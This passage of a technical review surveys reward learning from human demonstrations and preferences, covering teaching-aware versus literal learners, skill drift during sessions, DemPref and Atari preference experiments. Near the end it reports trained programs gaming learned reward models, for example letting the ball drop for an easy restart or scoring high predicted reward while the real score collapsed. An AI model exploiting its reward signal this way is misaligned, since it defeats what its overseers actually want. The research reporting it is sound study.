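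Keeping β_D high creates a different problem if the learner considers a third possibility, that the person likes purple and the tiles are worth 1. Under this possibility, the detour has a reward of 0.5. Five detours favour "likes purple" over "purple is merely safe" by 12 to 1. At β_P = 1, the person would have to state a preference for the direct route five times to bring these odds back to even. The teaching-aware learner avoids this error if it has the right model of the teacher, because it expects detours from someone who is only pointing out that purple is safe.

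### Which assumption is safer?

Usually nobody tells the learner whether a person is teaching. Milli and Dragan therefore ask which wrong guess does more harm. They write U for the payoff that the person and the robot share, such as the accuracy of the learned reward function, and prove that

$$U(\text{teacher, aware}) \ge U(\text{teacher, literal}) \ge U(\text{performer, literal}) \ge U(\text{performer, aware})$$

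The proof takes one line for each inequality:

- The teaching-aware learner is by definition the best response to a teacher, so with a teacher it does at least as well as the literal learner.
- The teacher chooses demonstrations to help the literal learner, so that learner does at least as well with a teacher as with a performer.
- The literal learner is the best response to a performer, so with a performer it does at least as well as the teaching-aware learner.

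It follows that treating a teacher as a performer is never worse than treating a performer as a teacher. This holds even if the person is neither noisy-optimal nor a good teacher, as long as their teaching doesn't make things worse for the literal learner.

But it doesn't show how large the differences are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarises the result as showing that a teaching-aware learner with a performer "always performs worse", but the two mistakes can be equally harmful or equally harmless. In the pavement example, suppose the grass is equally likely to be fine or off limits, and the robot is scored only on whether it guesses right. Both learners are then right every time with an ideal teacher and three times out of four with a performer. The teaching-aware learner is worse only because it's more confident when it's wrong, which matters once it has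 to combine the demonstration with other evidence.

The proof also does not establish how common teachers are. If nine people in ten teach, a learner that gains a lot from teachers can do badly with everyone else and still do well on average.

The ranking that Milli and Dragan proved can reverse if the learners aren't best responses. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) trained artificial teachers and learners with 100 demonstrations per goal. A "pragmatic" learner paired with a demonstrator that wasn't teaching identified the goal 61.3% of the time, compared with 49.6% for a literal learner paired with a teacher. The pragmatic learner's training also made it better at predicting its own goals from its behaviour, so its advantage probably came from better training rather than from its assumption about the demonstrator.

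### The same people, read both ways

Milli and Dragan next tested the ranking on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. Each learner guessed which of the eight reward functions was correct. The teaching-aware learner used the 2018 model, with settings that Ho and colleagues had chosen to make the model's demonstrations resemble human ones.

As the proof predicts, the teaching-aware learner did significantly worse with performers than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. Unexpectedly, the literal learner also did at least as well as the teaching-aware one when people were teaching. Its lead was not statistically significant, but the teaching-aware learner should have been clearly ahead. The teaching-aware learner was ahead with simulated teachers, so testing only in simulation would have led to choosing the wrong learner.

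Part of the reason seems to be that many people asked to teach didn't, or didn't always. The performer model better described 89.7% of the people asked to perform, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the teaching-aware learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

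They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two styles from one action to the next. A half-and-half mixture fitted the whole group best. Even a mixture with 1% of one style fitted far better than either pure model, probably because people sometimes do things to which a pure model gives almost zero probability. The best mixture also varied widely between people, and simulating this variation again reduced the teaching-aware learner's accuracy to 90%.

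This doesn't explain everything, because at 90% the teaching-aware learner would still have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must differ from the model in other ways. The mixture model predicted people much better, but giving it to the learner didn't improve the learner's accuracy.

Human observers seem to handle the question better. Ho and colleagues showed each new participant one of the tile demonstrations and asked which colours were safe. Demonstrations from the showing group multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to teach them multiplied the odds by only 1.14, with no clear sign that it misled those who were watching a performer. In the game with the green tiles, *Communication in Action* reports a larger benefit from showing, which multiplied the odds by about 2.3, and no benefit from telling observers about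 it.

For people, then, most of the benefit of teaching came from the demonstrations themselves, and a literal learner gets that benefit too. Knowing that someone is teaching adds a small gain, which a learner risks losing when its model of teachers is wrong.

### Predicting people and inferring what they want

Milli and Dragan prove that replacing a model of the demonstrator with one that predicts behaviour better can make the learned reward function worse. A model predicts well if it gives high probability to what people do, but reward inference depends only on how this probability differs from one reward function to another.

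For example, a hypothetical person might pause half the time under both reward A and reward B, but go left more often than right under A and right more often than left under B.

| Under reward A | Pause | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Model 2 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Under reward B, the figures for left and right are swapped in every row. Model 1 predicts the person better, with an average log-probability of −1.07 per action compared with −1.54 for model 2. But it has left and right the wrong way round, so a learner that uses it becomes more and more confident in the wrong reward function. Model 2 badly underestimates how often the person pauses, but this doesn't affect the learner's inference because pauses are equally common under both reward functions. Its ratio of left to right is correct, so the inference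 is correct too.

Milli and Dragan's example is less convincing. Their better predictor matches the data exactly and infers worse only because the learner starts by treating the two reward functions as equally likely, while one appears in the data twice as often as the other. With the right starting odds, the better predictor would also infer better. But the general point that better prediction doesn't guarantee better inference doesn't depend on that example, and the human data seem to illustrate it. The teaching model was better than the performer model at predicting people who were teaching, yet the learner that used it inferred the reward function no better.

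Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a more hopeful answer. They confirm that the worst case is bad: a tiny error in the model of the person, placed exactly on the actions that the learner happens to see, can produce a huge error in the reward. But under certain conditions they also prove an upper limit. If θ* is the true set of reward parameters and θ̃ is the learner's estimate, then

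$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c} \, \mathbb{E}\,[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde{\pi})]$$

The term on the right measures how far the assumed action probabilities π̃ are from the real ones π*, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The main condition is that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, has a single peak and curves downwards at a rate of at least c. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a parameter increases, it can't become more likely again as the parameter increases further.

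Hong and colleagues checked this with ten people playing a game that required landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then gave the learner a series of models of the player that mixed near-optimal play with this imitation. The closer the model was to human play, the more accurately the learner located the pad people were aiming for.

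This is good evidence that small modelling errors needn't ruin the result, but it doesn't show that a model that predicts behaviour better always infers the reward better. The theorem gives a lower upper bound on the error for a better model, and the actual error can still rise within that bound. Each model in the experiment also lay on a straight line between near-optimal play and the correct answer, and a researcher trying to improve a model of teachers has no such line to follow. The players were performing rather than teaching, so the study can't show whether a learner should assume that its demonstrator is teaching.

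### The case against reading people literally

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) reply to the robustness objection by arguing that a literal robot can leave people unable to tell it what they want.

Their proof generalises the pavement example. Suppose that the true goal has k equally good actions and a rival goal has m, including all k of the others. The robot starts with belief b in the true goal and then sees one of the k actions. However rational it assumes the person to be, its belief in the true goal can't rise above

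$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}$$

If the grass is off limits, only the pavement is a good route, so k = 1. If the grass is fine, there are two good routes, so m = 2. If b starts at 1/2, the ceiling is 2/3, which is the same as the literal learner's odds of 2 to 1.

In one example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. If the robot does not expect teaching and starts with a belief below 1/3 in the first shape, that belief stays below 1/2 whichever block the person places, so the robot always completes the second shape. A teaching-aware robot interprets a block at the side as a signal for the first shape and a block on top as a signal for the second, so the person can get either one. Each signal is also a correct move, so the person wastes no moves on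 teaching.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac conclude that assuming people are teaching makes a robot more responsive to them, whether or not the assumption is accurate. The block game casts doubt on this. A person who wants the second shape and isn't trying to signal will place their block at the side half the time, and the teaching-aware robot will then confidently build the first shape. The robot is easier to control only for people who know how it interprets their moves. The paper tests the method in simulation, without human participants.

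The ceiling is also less of a problem for a robot that can watch several demonstrations before it acts. If the choices are independent, each walk along the pavement doubles the literal learner's odds, so three walks give 8 to 1. A preference answer can also raise the odds. The argument for assuming that the human is teaching is therefore strongest when the robot must respond to a single action, and weaker when it learns from both demonstrations and preferences.

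### Teaching a physical robot

Most of this evidence comes from people moving markers on a screen. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In several, the robot wasn't learning anything. In three of these, its scripted movements, gaze and reactions were enough to make people change their demonstrations, exaggerate their actions and adjust their timing.

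How much a person teaches therefore depends partly on how the robot behaves while they demonstrate. If a researcher measures someone's β_D with a passive recording device, the value may be wrong when that person demonstrates to a robot that looks at them. A robot that tells people which features its learned reward function is missing, as in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, could also change their demonstrations.

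People who try to teach also aren't necessarily good at it. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) trained novices to choose more useful demonstrations of a movement skill, with guidance from an algorithm that identifies what a learner needs to see. With only eight demonstrations, the guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on the skill that people had practised and by 70% on skills they hadn't seen during training. Improvements this large suggest that the novices had been far from ideal teachers, who always pick the most informative example. A learner that assumes a high α would read too much into what an untrained person leaves out.

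Other detours have nothing to do with teaching. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, collected demonstrations from 40 non-experts who used a robot in a public space to add toppings to ice cream. Some of the wasted movement came from errors in controlling the robot, and some from people trying things out. A literal learner would take an abandoned attempt as weak evidence that the person wanted the robot to make it. A teaching-aware learner could make a worse mistake by assuming that the person had included the attempt for a reason.

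## Changes in skill during a session

Someone who abandons an attempt and tries another way is still learning the task, so their later demonstrations may be better than their early ones. A reward learner that uses a single β_D for the whole session assumes that the person's first attempt with an unfamiliar joystick is as reliable as their twentieth.

### Practice, fatigue, discovery and second thoughts

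A person's demonstrations can change during a session for at least four reasons. Only practice and fatigue are changes in noise.

| Change | Part of the model that changes | What the earlier demonstrations reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with the controller | β_D rises | The same goal, less reliably |
| Fatigue | β_D falls | The same goal, more reliably |
| Discovery of a better strategy | The choice set grows | The best option the person knew of |
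| Revision of the goal | The reward function changes | What the person used to want |

Suppose a person drives a robot the long way to a goal three times, then notices a shortcut and takes it twice. If time matters, the shortcut scores 2, the long way 1 and staying put 0. If time doesn't matter, both routes score 1 and staying put scores 0. If the learner includes the shortcut in the choice set for all five demonstrations, then at β_D = 1 they favour "time doesn't matter" by 2 to 1. If it instead leaves the shortcut out for the first three, when the person didn't know about it, those three carry no information about time, and the last two favour "time matters" by 2.5 to 1. Lowering β_D for the early demonstrations would also reduce the error, but it would weaken their evidence that the person wants to reach the goal.

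Practice can also enlarge the choice set. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) reports that novices tend to move one part of a robot at a time, while experienced operators more often overlap the movements. A person may be unable to make a smooth combined motion in the first hour but find it easy a few weeks later.

Revising the goal is different because the early demonstrations may contain no mistakes. Someone might start out wanting a robot to stack the plates, see that it can also load the dishwasher, and decide they want that instead. If they then answer preference queries, their answers will contradict the demonstrations, and no pair of noise parameters describes the change of goal.

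### One β_D for five demonstrations

Suppose that practice steadily raises a person's true β_D over five demonstrations, while the learner assumes the average, 0.8, for all of them.

| Demonstration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True β_D | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Weight at a constant 0.8, as a share of the correct weight | 400% | 160% | 100% | 73% | 57% |

The learner gives the first demonstration four times its correct weight and the last 57% of its correct weight. In the two-route example, each demonstration shifts the log-odds between the two reward functions by its β_D. If the person takes the wide route in the first three demonstrations and the short one in the last two, a learner using the constant β_D puts 69% probability on the wrong reward function. With the true values, it would put 73% on the right one.

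If the errors are random, that sequence is bad luck. Over all the sequences this person could produce, a learner that uses the constant favours the correct reward function 82% of the time, compared with 85% for a learner that knows every value, so using the constant reduces accuracy only slightly. The constant does more harm when beginners' errors are systematic. Someone who can't yet make a tight turn will steer wide every time, so we should expect three wide demonstrations followed by two short ones.

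The timing of calibration matters more than the shape of the curve. If all five demonstrations agree, together they should count as much as four preference answers at β_P = 1. A researcher who calibrated β_D just before the first demonstration would get 0.2 and count all five as one answer, while one who calibrated just after the last would get 1.4 and count them as seven.

### How fast people improve

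Graves, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation*, had sixteen pairs of people, most new to operating robots, use two humanoid robots to lift a crate and turn it over in each of four blocks. The time to turn the crate over fell by about 25% per block, from a median of 81 seconds in the first to 39 in the last, and had not clearly levelled off. Turning the crate back, which always came second, took about 30 seconds at the start and showed no clear improvement. A person's β_D may therefore rise on one task and stay flat on another within the same session.

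The improvement was also uneven. The median times for the harder flip were 81, 60, 65 and 39 seconds, and individual attempts varied much more. A rough calculation from the reported variation suggests that over a third of attempts would be slower than the same pair's attempt one block earlier.

People who already know a task still need practice with the controller. In the simulated eye, Hoxha and colleagues found that with practice, people using the robot became 27 seconds faster and made 14 fewer separate movements per trial. The surgeons and residents improved steeply, as the novices did, although they had no room left to improve when holding the instrument by hand. The gap between hand and robot didn't detectably change on measures that depend on the robot's speed limit and joint range, which practice can't alter.

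Learning also continues after the first few trials. The Maniformer team followed six operators whose output rose from between 180 and 400 successful items an hour to between 790 and 1,030 over five to seven weeks. A new control setting can also restart part of this learning. *Smooth Operator* (2026) tested programs that translate a person's hand movements into a robot's. People became about 0.25 seconds faster per trial over the whole study, but they improved much more clearly within each block of trials that used a single program.

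Evidence on fatigue is more limited. In the Maniformer team's tests, people worked for about 62 minutes with a flat screen before they reported discomfort, but 19 with a virtual-reality headset. These figures come from nine or fewer sessions per device, and they don't show when the demonstrations got worse. In the crate study, 18 of the 32 operators reported substantial motion sickness from the headset, but Graves and colleagues detected no difference in how fast the affected pairs worked.

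Practice and fatigue may also cancel out, so a flat average doesn't show that nothing changed. A rest break could help separate them, because rest should relieve fatigue without erasing much of the benefit of practice. *FOMI* (2026), a comparison of devices for collecting demonstrations, had a suitable schedule, with three ten-minute sessions per device and task and two-minute breaks between them. But it reports only the average over the three sessions, which hides any trend. Equipment can also drift. The robots' thumbs lost some of their range during the crate study, which a learner could mistake for a decline in the operators' skill.

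None of these studies inferred a reward function. Few studies seem to measure drift and reward inference together, so the size of the bias from drift in real sessions is mostly unknown.

### Demonstrations from the least practised hands

When demonstrations come first and preferences are used for refinement, the person gives every demonstration while their skill is improving fastest. With the five values above, the first three demonstrations should have a total weight of 1.5, but a constant 0.8 gives them 2.4. The proof by Bıyık and colleagues that demonstrations should come first assumes that a demonstration is equally informative whenever the person gives it, which isn't true of someone still learning the controls.

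People don't necessarily choose this order themselves. In *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback* (2024), 58 people taught a simulated arm to reach for targets and could choose when to demonstrate and when to evaluate what the robot did. They tended to give evaluations earlier than demonstrations. Asking for preferences first might help people discover better strategies before they demonstrate, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because watching videos gives no practice with a joystick.

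Warm-up trials give practice, and they can also let some discoveries and changes of goal happen before recording starts. They are unlikely to remove an improvement that continues for weeks, and long warm-ups add fatigue. The pairs in the crate study rehearsed the flip by hand and had two minutes of free practice with the robots before each block, but they still got much faster from one block to the next.

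Counterbalancing means varying the order between people, for example by having half of them demonstrate first and the other half answer preference questions first. Graves and colleagues ordered their four feedback conditions so that each came equally often in every position and equally often after each of the others. This stops practice from favouring one condition on average, but practice still adds variation to the results. They estimated that the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 45% or more in completion time.

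Counterbalancing is therefore useful for comparing β_D with β_P across a group. In the seven-person study by Ghosal and colleagues, everyone demonstrated first, so part of the gap between the two could come from practice. But counterbalancing doesn't help a robot that learns from one person, who gives their demonstrations in one order. It can also fail for a group if the order effects are asymmetric, for instance if demonstrating changes what people want but answering questions doesn't change how they steer.

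### Which demonstrations to keep

If early demonstrations are worse, an obvious response is to throw some away. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports an influential test of how much the quality of demonstrations matters, though it compared different people instead of different stages of a session. For the robomimic datasets, two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators each gave 50 demonstrations per task. When the task was to fit a square nut over a rod, a program that imitated the experienced pair succeeded 59% of the time, while one that imitated the inexperienced pair succeeded 22% of the time.

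The weaker demonstrations hurt one program and helped another. Adding the inexperienced pair's demonstrations to the experienced pair's lowered the success of plain imitation from 59% to 47%, but it raised the success of a program that also used information from earlier steps from 66% to 73%. These programs copied behaviour and didn't infer a reward function, but the result is a reason not to assume that a beginner's demonstrations are worthless.

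More recent methods select individual demonstrations automatically. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) first trains a robot on all the demonstrations and lets it attempt the task. A small classifier learns to distinguish the robot's successful attempts from its failures, and the method discards the demonstrations that look more like failures. The human had succeeded in every demonstration, but some used strategies that the robot couldn't repeat reliably, such as picking up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. Retraining on the rest raised the success rate by 15 to 35 percentage points.

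For reward learning, discarding a demonstration amounts to setting its β_D to 0. This method would choose which demonstrations to discard based on what the robot can repeat, which may have little to do with what the person wants. If someone switched to a better strategy halfway through, the method could keep the demonstrations of the old strategy because they are easier for the robot to repeat.

Selecting for short, direct movements has a different risk, because it can exclude useful movements. Maniformer found that robots trained on demonstrations with detours reproduced about 90% of the extra distance but only 45% of the extra jerkiness, which is roughly what we would expect if the detours were systematic and much of the jerkiness was random. This is a good reason to filter out detours, but in one task some extra movement was essential. When operators leaned the robot over to look for a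 hidden block before reaching, the trained robot chose the correct arm every time, compared with about half the time when they reached straight for the block. A filter based on path length alone would penalise the demonstrations in which operators looked first.

It may be better to help people improve as they go. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar et al., 2026) describes a system that comments on each demonstration as soon as it ends, using measures such as jerkiness and time spent idle. In a pilot with three novices, the one who received the comments improved faster, but one person is very weak evidence. If the same demonstrations are used for reward learning, the learner should also take the comments into account. Otherwise it may infer that the person cares about smoothness when they were following the system's advice.

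### Improvement as evidence

Some methods treat the change itself as a clue to what a person wants. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that the person moves from an old policy π₁ to a new one π₂ by the rule

$$\pi_2(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)$$

Here Q^π₁(s, a) is the expected total reward, plus a bonus for staying unpredictable, from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy. The constant 1/α plays the role of β_D, so this person improves by repeatedly re-planning around their latest behaviour, without becoming less noisy. Jacq and colleagues prove that an observer can then recover the reward function from two successive policies, apart from differences that don't affect the best behaviour. In a gridworld, the observing program learned to behave optimally from seeing a random policy and one improvement,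 although the program it had watched was still far from optimal.

The method also worked on three of four simulated robots, where the observer eventually outperformed the program it had watched. It failed on the fourth, a one-legged hopper, where the observer ended up performing worse than the hopper had at the start. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the hopper fell over so often early on that lying on the ground looked rewarding.

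Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, drop the assumption of steady improvement. They describe the person's policy by a list of adjustable numbers θ, and assume that each change in θ is a step in the direction that would raise the expected reward fastest. The method looks for the reward weights w that best explain the observed steps:

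$$\min_{w} \sum_t \left\lVert (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t) - \alpha_t \, \nabla_\theta \psi_t \, w \right\rVert^2$$

The matrix ∇ψ contains the effect of each adjustment on each feature total, and α_t is the step size, which the method also estimates. A step in the right direction can still overshoot and make performance worse, so the method does not require every update to be an improvement. It learned a useful reward function for the hopper. However, the experiments on simulated robots left out the first ten updates because they were too noisy, and a person's first few demonstrations are often all that a reward learner has. A later paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), assumes that the observer knows the step size in advance.

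Using the direction of change could help a learner that gives speed too little weight because the controller is slow. If each demonstration is faster than the last, the method would infer that time matters. But practice makes people faster whether or not they care about speed. In the simulated eye, time and the number of movements improved while the measures limited by the hardware did not, so the method might conclude that people cared only about what they could improve. If people slowed down because they were tired, the method would make the opposite error and infer that they wanted slower movements.

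Both methods have been tried only on simulated learners, and the robomimic results are a reason for caution, because a mixture of good and bad human demonstrations evidently isn't much like a program's training history. Mandlekar and colleagues recorded some of their datasets from a program at successive stages of its training. On one task, moving a can between bins, a reinforcement learning method called BCQ had 75% success with these recordings, against 65% for plain imitation. With recordings from the six human operators, BCQ had 63% success, against 86% for imitation.

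*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) considers people who are still learning what they like. The person repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards and experiences the reward each time, while the robot sees only the choices. If someone's first try of a good option goes badly, they may never choose it again, and each later choice then looks to the robot like more evidence that they dislike it.

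The simulated people followed one of five learning strategies. After five choices, a robot that assumed the person was noisy-optimal and already knew the rewards always estimated the rewards less accurately than a robot that knew the person's strategy. For three of the five strategies, its estimate was worse than its starting belief.

The people who were easiest to learn from weren't always the best at the task. A person who repeats an option after a reward and switches after a disappointment never settles on the best one, but a robot can infer from each choice how the previous one turned out. Chan and colleagues show that a robot can use this information to help the person do as well as an ideal learner, provided it knows the person's strategy. For one common strategy, choosing the best option so far but occasionally trying one at random, every wrong model of the person made the robot's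 help harmful.

Rewards are also hard to infer from a person who learns too well. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that if we know only that someone's average loss per choice shrinks to zero, we can recover their best option but not, in general, how they value the others, because they may stop choosing them. If the person instead keeps a fixed β while their estimates of the rewards become accurate, we can recover all the values, up to a constant, from how often they choose each option. In the first case, comparisons could provide the missing information, since we can ask about options the person has stopped choosing.

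## What happened when people replaced the simulated teachers

Few experiments have given a learner both demonstrations and preferences from real people and then compared the outcome with a simulation. DemPref comes closest, because its designers used a simulated person to decide how many demonstrations and preferences to collect from real people.

### How DemPref learns

As *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* sets it out, DemPref begins with a belief spread evenly over all weight vectors w of length 1 or less. After n demonstrations, the belief becomes

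$$P(w \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto \exp\left(\beta_D \sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot \Phi(\xi_i)\right)$$

The learner then asks the person to choose between two trajectories, A and B. It searches for the pair that maximises

$$\min\left\{\mathbb{E}[1 - P(A \mid w)],\; \mathbb{E}[1 - P(B \mid w)]\right\}$$

Here P(A | w) is the probability that a person with weights w would pick A, and the expectation is over the learner's current belief. Each term is the expected share of that belief ruled out if the person gives that answer, so the learner looks for a question on which even the less informative answer rules out a lot. After each answer, the learner updates its belief with the noisy-optimal formula and chooses another question. The 2019 settings were β_D = 0.1 and β_P = 5, the same 1:50 ratio as in the later version.

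In an optional step called iterated correction, the person ranks their demonstration against the two new trajectories, and the top-ranked one carries over to the next question. The person can therefore tell the learner directly that their own demonstration was poor. In simulation, this helped more when the demonstration was bad. The researchers generated 100 demonstrations in a driving simulator and started one learner from the worst and another from the best. To match what iterated correction achieved in 10 questions, a learner using ordinary questions needed well over 25 when it started from the worst demonstration and about 20 when it started from the best.

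Even without this step, a learner that started with a single planned demonstration needed fewer questions. To match the accuracy it reached after 10 questions, a learner that started with none needed 30 in the driving simulator, 35 when landing a spacecraft and 20 when reaching with a simulated Fetch arm. On the real robot, each question took about 45 seconds to generate, so asking 10 to 25 fewer would save between 7 and 19 minutes.

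Three demonstrations did worse than one only on the reaching task. They helped further with landing, and briefly with driving. An optimiser produced all of these demonstrations, so extra ones can mislead this learner even without human error.

One possible cause is that the belief formula leaves out the sum over alternative trajectories, so the most probable weight vector points in the direction of the demonstrations' feature totals. Suppose one feature is the distance from an obstacle that happens to be far away. Every possible path then has a large total for that feature. The full noisy-optimal formula would cancel this out because all the alternatives share it. The shortened formula instead treats the large distance as something the person wanted, even though it came from the layout of the scene.

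### Fifteen people and a robot arm

In the user study, 15 people each trained a real Fetch arm with two systems. The task was to bring the gripper as close as possible to a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. One system learned from five demonstrations given by keyboard. The other, DemPref without iterated correction, learned from one demonstration and 15 questions. The researchers chose these amounts because a simulated agent learned about equally well from both. They counterbalanced the order of the two systems.

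After watching each robot make three attempts, participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better than the robot trained only on demonstrations (p = 0.0201), and they preferred DemPref for training a robot in future (also p = 0.0201). In many cases the robot trained only on demonstrations did not even reach for the goal. If real people had behaved like the simulated agent, we might expect the two robots to have done about equally well.

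Part of the failure came from the test scene, so this result doesn't by itself show how much worse human demonstrations are than simulated ones. The researchers tested the robots in arrangements that differed from the training scene, including one where the block stood closer to the robot. The demonstration-only learner had often put too much weight on avoiding the block, so the penalty for moving past it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. A robot with the same reward function could have looked sensible in the original scene.

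The simulated agent had not faced this test when the researchers matched the two systems on how close the learned weights came to the true ones. Systems matched this way may still behave differently once the block moves, so some of the gap might have appeared with simulated demonstrators too.

The human part of the failure has several possible causes that would all look the same in the demonstrations. People may steer far around the block because they can't steer accurately with a keyboard, because they are afraid of hitting it, or because they are exaggerating the swing to show the robot that the block matters. The participants had trouble with the keyboard, but that doesn't show how much of the excess weight came from the controls.

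The researchers also didn't measure the participants' true reward functions. They told participants what to aim for but not how many centimetres of clearance were worth a centimetre of progress towards the goal, so a participant could have valued clearance highly. Without the true weights, we can't calculate how much each source biased the estimate or in which direction.

The design also removed four demonstrations and added 15 questions at the same time. A third robot trained on one demonstration alone would have shown whether the answers corrected the reward function or whether having four fewer demonstrations distorted it less. The study does show that two sets of feedback that looked equivalent in simulation gave very different results with human teachers.

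Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Several disliked waiting for each question, and one found it hard to tell what the questions were meant to find out. Bıyık and colleagues later took the person's ability to answer into account when choosing questions, recognizing that answers, like demonstrations, can be wrong.

### Demonstrations turned into answers

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined the two sources on a larger scale a year before DemPref. The researchers trained programs to play nine Atari games without seeing the score. An expert game tester supplied recorded games, and each program began by imitating them. An annotator then compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a neural network learned a reward function that predicted the annotator's choices. The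 program trained on that reward and produced new clips for the annotator to compare, and the cycle repeated.

In some experiments, the system also generated preference labels automatically from the demonstrations. After the annotator compared 500 pairs of clips from the imitating program, the system matched each of those 1,000 clips with a random clip from the expert's games and recorded that the expert's clip was better. It treated these labels the same as the annotator's answers. This method gives the demonstrations a weight without a choice of β_D, but the designer still determines how much they count relative to the annotator's answers by deciding how many labels to generate. These experiments used 1,000 automatic labels and up to 6,800 from the annotator.

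The automatic labels helped in Hero, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, where a program has to explore for a long time before it scores. They did harm in Breakout. A strong Breakout player tunnels through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it, but the expert had never done this. Each label ranked the expert's play as better, so the labels repeated this omission a thousand times.

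Imitating demonstrations could also limit a program's performance. In the racing game Enduro, the expert averaged 641 points. Programs that learned from preferences alone scored about 1,600, while those that also used demonstrations and automatic labels scored about 1,200. Ibarz and colleagues tried gradually removing the pressure to imitate, which improved results in Enduro but worsened them in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the program depended on the expert.

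Humans provided all the demonstrations in these experiments, but the annotator was usually a program that chose whichever clip had earned more points. When contractors annotated the clips instead, the results were similar in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

Random mistakes explain only part of this. The contractors' labels contradicted the score 5% to 10% of the time, but when Ibarz and colleagues added random mistakes to the simulated answers at that rate, performance barely dropped in most games. It did drop in Montezuma's Revenge, but people had also judged that game by a different standard from the score. They marked clips down when the character died, which costs no points, and the program became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the program sometimes let the ball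 drop because the restart offered an easy hit.

The annotators also seemed to favour clips in which the program was moving in a promising direction, perhaps to encourage it. The program responded by repeating those movements without getting any further.

These differences between human and simulated labels were measured in very few runs, since Ibarz and colleagues trained only one reward model per game from human answers. But they are early evidence that people's comparisons, like their demonstrations, have systematic errors. Montezuma's Revenge may also show a problem with using demonstrations and comparisons to correct each other. An expert player presumably tries not to die either, so the demonstrations would not have shown the learner that dying carried no penalty.

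### How far to trust the answers

DemPref's success and the seven-person study by Ghosal and colleagues both suggest relying on preferences when demonstrations look unreliable, but this works only if people's answers follow their reward function, as the simulated answers do by construction.

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough comparison of human and simulated answers. The researchers trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. For each pair of clips, 50 people chose the better example of the task, called a tie, or said they couldn't tell, and the learner used the majority answer. More than 2,000 people took part. The simulated judge always chose the clip with the higher score on the benchmark's reward function.

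The table gives the robots' performance on a scale where 1 is the performance reached by training on the benchmark reward. In the first experiment, the learner received only one round of feedback, and people and the program gave feedback on the same clips. In the second, it received ten rounds during the first 190,000 steps of training, then trained without feedback until step 500,000.

| Task | One round: people, program | Ten rounds, up to the last: people, program | Ten rounds, after the last: people, program |
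|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66, 0.54 | 0.59, 0.60 | 0.61, 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87, 0.69 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.80, 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01, 0.96 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.53, 0.60 |

People's answers were slightly more useful at the start. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that this was because people could rate two flailing robots as equal, while the program always chose one. The two sets of answers then led to nearly identical performance until feedback stopped. After that, robots trained on the simulated answers kept improving, and those trained on people's answers fell behind, most of all at standing.

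Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to guide a robot once its behaviour is close to the target. The timing also fits a related explanation, which is that the robot can exploit remaining errors in the learned reward once feedback stops. Until then, people can mark down bad behaviour as soon as it appears in the clips. Ibarz and colleagues saw something similar in three games. When they froze a finished reward model and trained a new program on it, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed.

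Taking the majority answer from 50 people should remove most random slips, so much of the remaining gap is probably systematic. The participants' growing agreement also suggests this. Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. It rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, just before the human-trained robots fell behind.

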